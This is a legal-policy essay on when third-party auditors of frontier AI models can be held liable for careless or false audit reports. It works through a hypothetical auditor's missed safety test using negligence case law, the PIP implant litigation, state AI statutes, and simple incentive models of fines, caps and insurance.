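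Section 30.1 of the Illinois Public Accounting Act limits who can sue licensed accountants and their firms. Except in cases of fraud or intentional misrepresentation, someone other than the client can sue only if the accountant knew that a primary intent of the client was to benefit or influence that person. If the accountant names the intended users in writing and sends them a copy, only the client and those users can sue for negligence.

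The table applies these rules to the bank's negligence claim. The New York row uses a later version of the *Ultramares* rule, which Lucas also describes.

| Rule | What the bank must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Cedar knew the bank would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and its conduct showed that it understood this | Fails, because Cedar had no dealings with the bank |
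| Section 552 (California and many other states) | Cedar meant the report to guide lenders like this one, or knew that Alder did | Fails, unless Alder had told Cedar about its plan to borrow |
| Illinois accountants' statute | Cedar knew that a primary intent of Alder was to influence this bank | Fails, if Cedar is a licensed accounting firm |
| Foreseeability (a few states) | Cedar could have foreseen that Alder would use the report with lenders | May succeed |

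*Economic Harm*, a set of law readings hosted by Harvard, describes the foreseeability rule as "generally disfavored". So in most states, people who read a published AI audit and lose money will have no negligence claim against the auditor. The Illinois act requires the developer to put the report on its website, but the auditor cannot learn from publication alone who will use the report or for what deal.

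Cardozo held, however, that an auditor can owe damages even to strangers for fraud, which includes "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". Besides giving its opinion that Alder had complied, Cedar stated as a fact that it had examined every set of results, although its employee had seen none for the March release. The bank might win without having had any contact with Cedar if it could show that Cedar knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

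The Illinois report must describe the auditor's methodology and the information it reviewed. This requirement matters for liability because it covers facts about the auditor's own work. A false statement of those facts, such as a claim to have read a file that did not exist, is much harder to defend than a mistaken opinion, which the auditor can defend as a matter of judgement.

A regulator may also count as an intended reader. In *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court* (1998), California's insurance commissioner sued an insurer's auditor, which argued that under *Bily* it owed no duty to the interests the commissioner represented. The appeal court let the claim continue because insurers must file such audits so that the commissioner can rely on them. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor may owe a duty of care to the officials who receive its report. But the commissioner sued over money lost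 when the insurer failed. The Illinois attorney general would rarely lose money by trusting Cedar, so this route may not lead to many claims.

### People whom the model physically harmed

The injured worker starts in a better legal position than the bank. The court quoted in *Economic Harm* applied ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness injured someone, but not when it caused only financial loss.

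The main reasons *Bily* gave for protecting auditors also apply less well to the worker. Lucas argued that investors and lenders can protect themselves by doing their own research or paying for a guarantee. A plant worker cannot negotiate with the auditor of an AI model that a stranger will use in an attack. Two of the court's other points still apply. An auditor sees mostly what the client shows it, so its share of the blame may be small compared with the damages, and heavy liability may make audits expensive or hard to obtain.

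Section 324A of the *Restatement* covers people who perform a service for one party that protects another. It applies if Cedar should have recognised that its work was necessary for the protection of people like the worker. Checking whether Alder carries out its safety tests could well qualify. The worker must then show that Cedar failed to take reasonable care and that at least one of these is true:

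- **Cedar's carelessness increased the risk.** This is doubtful, because Alder had already released the model without the test. Failing to discover a danger usually does not count as increasing it.
- **Cedar had taken over a duty that Alder owed the worker.** This is also doubtful. Cedar agreed to check Alder's safety work, not to do it.
- **Someone relied on Cedar, and the harm followed.** This is the worker's best route. If Alder cancelled its own internal review because Cedar was going to check the same records, Alder relied on the audit. The worker does not need to have read it.

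Courts have applied similar reasoning to companies that test or endorse products. *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967) concerned an extinguisher that exploded and caused injuries. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing company, had tested and approved the design. A federal court in Delaware refused to end the case in UL's favour before trial, because section 324A could make UL liable if it had tested the design carelessly.

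In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval and slipped in them on a vinyl floor. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. The publisher had endorsed the shoes for its own profit, and she said she had bought them because of the seal. But the court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

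*Hempstead* is the more useful case for the plant worker, who never saw Cedar's report. *Hanberry* would better suit a hospital patient who chose an AI system for its safety certificate and was injured because the system was faulty. Neither case matches Cedar's exactly, because UL and the magazine vouched for a product, while Cedar only reported on whether Alder kept its promises. A laboratory that tests a model and declares its safeguards adequate would be closer to UL. It would therefore probably face a greater risk of being sued than a compliance auditor, which is awkward for lawmakers who want more testing.

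If Cedar is an accounting firm, it has another possible defence. The Illinois accountants' statute limits outsiders' claims for "civil damages" arising from professional services, and its wording does not exempt injury claims from that limit. Its drafters probably had financial losses in mind, and a court might apply the limit only to those. If it did not, an accounting firm could escape a claim that a specialist AI evaluator would face for the same mistake.

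### Would a better audit have prevented the injury?

The worker must prove both that Cedar was careless and that the injury would probably not have happened if Cedar had done its job.

Suppose an accurate report in November had an 80% chance of leading Alder to run the missing test at once, the test had an 80% chance of revealing the danger, and Alder's repair had a 75% chance of stopping the attacker. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%. A worker who must prove that prevention was more likely than not would narrowly lose.

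Juries do not usually multiply percentages, but Cedar's lawyers would dispute each step. The Illinois act helps them because it does not require a developer to stop using its model after a bad report. The worker's case would be stronger if a failed audit automatically suspended the model, because no one would have to guess what Alder would have done.

### The breast implant cases in Europe

European courts have heard claims against a safety certifier whose client deceived it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that assessed PIP's quality system under EU law. It announced its several visits to the factory beforehand and did not discover the fraud. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt. Many women then sued TÜV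 Rheinland, partly because PIP could not pay them.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued for €40,000 in the German courts, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. It ruled in 2017 that a notified body does not have a general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages.

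Schmitt lost in Germany later that year because she did not show that TÜV Rheinland had overlooked any such warning sign. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, the country's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

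Under the Court of Justice's approach, Cedar would risk being held liable. It could not have been expected to discover a convincing forgery, but it had a test plan without any results, a warning sign that should make an assessor look further. The ruling applies to notified bodies for medical devices, so it would be most relevant to the notified bodies that assess high-risk systems under the AI Act. It would not directly cover an auditor in Illinois.

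The litigation took more than ten years, partly because a notified body's duties were unclear. The EU's later medical device rules are clearer and require surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. AI laws could avoid some of this uncertainty by listing the checks an auditor must always perform, such as reading the results of every test the framework requires.

### What the AI laws do to a bad auditor

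| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois's SB 315 | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor signs | A certification of the results | A certification of the results | A statement that the audit followed the act |
| Penalty for the auditor | A fine | None | Removal from the registry, and referral for enforcement |
| Who can act | Attorney general | Nobody, under the act itself | Government Operations Agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants |
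| Can an injured person sue under the act? | It gives no such right | Expressly no | It gives no such right |

SB 1047 was the only one of the three to set fines for auditors. Its enrolled text prohibited an auditor from "knowingly" making a material misrepresentation in the audit report. The attorney general could also have sought a fine if an auditor broke the bill's other audit rules intentionally or with reckless disregard. Simple carelessness was not enough, so Cedar would not have been fined if its employee had misread a date. Ticking a box for results the employee had not seen might have counted as reckless.

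The penalty clause contained drafting errors. It cited paragraph 6 of the audit rules, which required the developer to publish the report, when it evidently meant paragraph 7, which banned misrepresentation. As written, the $50,000 limit for a first violation applied only to a section about computing centres. Later violations carried fines of up to $100,000 each, with a combined limit of $10 million for related violations. A court could probably have worked out what the Legislature meant, but an auditor facing a fine could have used the errors to contest it.

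SB 1047 would also have voided contract terms that waived liability for violations of the bill. That might have stopped an auditor from using a liability cap in its contract to avoid paying for such violations. Neither of the two enacted laws has a similar rule.

The Illinois act has the lead auditor sign the report to certify the results, but it sets no penalty for a false certification. The state's emergency management agency can fine companies for missing or false disclosure statements, but auditors do not file these. The act's other civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can seek them. The act also says it creates no private right to sue. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, New York's RAISE Act has the same provision, but California's SB 53 does not.

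Although the Illinois act creates no private right to sue, the worker could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against Cedar, because another section of the act preserves everyone's rights under existing law. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the worker could use that requirement to argue what a careful auditor would have done.

Getting the evidence would be harder. The act exempts an auditor's working papers from public-records requests if they reach the state, so the worker would have to obtain them through the court. There may also be few papers, because Alder can stop Cedar from taking notes or keeping copies. The lack of records could also hurt an honest auditor, which might be unable to prove it had done the work.

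AB 1405 relies on auditors' need to stay in business. According to the final text on the CalMatters page, any violation is grounds for removing an auditor from the registry and referring it to the attorney general or another authority. From 2029, removal would shut a firm out of the California market for audits the act covers. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem. This is fair to an auditor that filed an incomplete form, but it is hard to see how Cedar could correct its audit after the explosion.

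The act does not set a fine, so the attorney general would have to rely on a penalty in another law. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version lists a ban on knowing misrepresentations in audit reports, but the final text leaves it out. A deliberate lie would still break the act's requirement of objective professional judgement, but an explicit ban would have been easier to enforce.

AB 1405 is the most useful enacted law against a careless auditor because it does not require proof that the auditor lied or that anyone was harmed. But the agency can investigate only after someone reports a possible violation. Apart from the auditor, usually only the developer will have the full report, and it has little reason to complain about an audit that was too lenient.

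### What happens if auditors pay for everything, or for nothing?

A simple calculation shows why the choice of rule matters. The numbers are invented except for the fee, which is roughly the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second assurance level.

Cedar charges $1 million for an audit. A careful audit costs Cedar $800,000 and a careless one costs $600,000. A careful auditor still misses a serious safety failing in 2% of audits, because some failings are well hidden, and a careless auditor misses one in 6% of audits. One in 50 missed failings leads to a $1 billion disaster that a correct report would have prevented.

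After a careful audit, the chance of such a disaster is 2% × 2%, or 0.04%, so the average loss is $400,000 per audit. After a careless audit, the chance is 0.12% and the average loss is $1.2 million. Being careless therefore saves Cedar $200,000 but raises the average loss to everyone else by $800,000.

| Rule | Cedar's average result if careful | Cedar's average result if careless |
|---|---|---|
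| Cedar never pays | $200,000 profit | $400,000 profit |
| Cedar pays only for disasters that its carelessness caused | $200,000 profit | $400,000 loss |
| The same rule, but Cedar has only $50 million | $200,000 profit | $360,000 profit |
| Cedar pays for every disaster after a missed failing (strict liability) | $200,000 loss | $800,000 loss |

If Cedar never pays damages, it makes twice as much money by being careless. Concern for its reputation might restrain it, but a disaster follows only about one careless audit in 800, so most careless auditors would never be found out this way.

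Under strict liability, Cedar would lose money on an average audit even if it were careful. It could raise its fee to $1.4 million, which a developer with $2 billion in revenue could easily pay. Auditors would leave the market because they would need someone able to pay $1 billion if the disaster happened, not because of the average cost. With eight careful audits a year, Cedar would face such a disaster about once every 300 years on average, but it could happen in the first year. An insurer might refuse the risk or charge far more than the average loss. Small evaluators would probably leave first, although they may have the most technical skill.

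Under the negligence rule in the second row, Cedar has good reason to be careful and does not pay for failings that nobody could have found. But a firm with only $50 million cannot lose more than that, so carelessness adds just $40,000 to its expected loss per audit (0.08% of $50 million), much less than the $200,000 it saves. A negligence rule therefore does little to deter a small firm unless the firm must carry insurance.

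Courts also make mistakes. The court in *Bily* warned that, with hindsight, few audits would escape criticism. If Cedar were careful but courts still blamed it for half of the disasters it could not have prevented, it would pay an average of $200,000 per audit. That would take all of its profit, and a negligence rule would start to work like strict liability.

### Caps and insurance

A cap on liability makes the risk small enough to insure, but a low cap removes most of the incentive to be careful. In this example, damages would have to reach $250 million to remove the financial gain from carelessness, because 0.08% of that is the $200,000 Cedar saves by being careless. German law caps an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company at €16 million. At that level, a careless Cedar would expect to pay about €13,000 in damages per audit.

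A cap also leaves someone else to bear any losses above it. This is easier to justify if the developer remains fully liable, since it built the model and skipped the test. But Alder went bankrupt, as PIP and Osborne did. Auditors tend to become the main defendants when their client has no money left, which is also when a cap hurts victims most. A law that caps auditors' liability should therefore require developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund.

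American securities law offers a model that falls between full liability and none. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers accountants who agree to be named as having certified part of the document a company uses to offer shares to the public. As Lucas explains, buyers of the shares can sue over a false statement without proving fraud, but damages cannot exceed the size of the offering. The accountant can escape liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

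An AI law could borrow most of this by specifying who may sue, capping the auditor's liability in advance, and making the auditor prove that it took reasonable care. Shifting the burden of proof makes sense because the auditor and the developer hold the records. The shift would be unfair if the developer could stop the auditor from keeping notes, so the auditor would need a right to preserve its evidence somewhere secure.

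Compulsory insurance would help with the problem of small firms. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance, unless their government takes on the liability. None of the three American laws in the table requires this. An insurer that expects to pay for Cedar's mistakes has a reason to inspect its methods and charge it more if they are poor. Without those inspections and higher charges, insurance could make Cedar less careful, because someone else would pay. The policy should leave Cedar with a meaningful share of any loss.

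Insurers may struggle to price liability cover for auditors because they have no history of frontier AI audits from which to estimate how often auditors miss something or how much the mistake costs. *Bily* describes a similar dispute about accountants. Courts in New Jersey and Wisconsin assumed that accountants could insure themselves against wider liability, while the California court expected audits to become more expensive and harder to get. Lawmakers could require modest cover at first and raise the amount as insurers gain experience.

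### Punishing lies and careless work differently

SB 1047's knowledge standard would have protected auditors from fines for honest mistakes. This is sensible when penalties are severe, since few qualified people would take the job if one misjudgement could ruin them. But a standard based only on knowledge gives auditors a reason not to look for problems. If Cedar never asks for the test results, it won't know they are missing. SB 1047 partly addressed this by also penalising reckless violations, and other laws should do the same.

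Ordinary carelessness needs a smaller penalty that applies more often. If re-checks caught one careless audit in five, a $1 million fine would cost Cedar an average of $200,000 per careless audit. That would cancel what Cedar saves by being careless, just as damages of $250 million would after a disaster. The fine would not depend on anyone getting hurt, and Cedar could afford it. At the same detection rate, SB 1047's $50,000 fine would have cost an average of only $10,000 per careless audit.

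A reasonable system would combine these approaches. Auditors who lied or acted recklessly would face unlimited liability. Careless auditors would pay moderate fines if a re-check exposed them. If someone was injured, they would also owe damages up to a fixed limit, covered by insurance. Auditors who followed and recorded the required steps would owe nothing for missing a well-hidden problem.

### Protecting an auditor from the developer

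An honest auditor may also be sued by the company it criticises. If Cedar had reported the missing test, Alder might have lost customers and sued Cedar for defamation, breach of confidence or bad work. Even a weak lawsuit can cost a small auditor more than it earned from the audit, and the threat of one may be enough to make it soften its report.

The worker and the bank would have trouble suing Cedar over a report that was too favourable, but Alder can sue under its contract over one that was too harsh. Cedar therefore has a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to give Alder the benefit of the doubt. Existing defamation law often protects statements made in good faith under a legal duty, and truth is a defence. But neither the Illinois act nor AB 1405 specifically protects auditors from such suits.

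Legislators could bar a developer from suing over a finding that the auditor reached in good faith and supported with recorded evidence. They could also void contract terms that make the auditor pay for business the developer loses after an unfavorable report. The developer would still need a remedy for mistakes, because a false finding could do it serious damage. The developer could publish a reply, ask for a second auditor to recheck the finding, and sue if it could show that the auditor had lied or acted recklessly.

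This protection should cover only claims by the developer. A general immunity for "good-faith findings" would also protect Cedar from the injured worker's claim, since Cedar may have sincerely believed that Alder ran every test.
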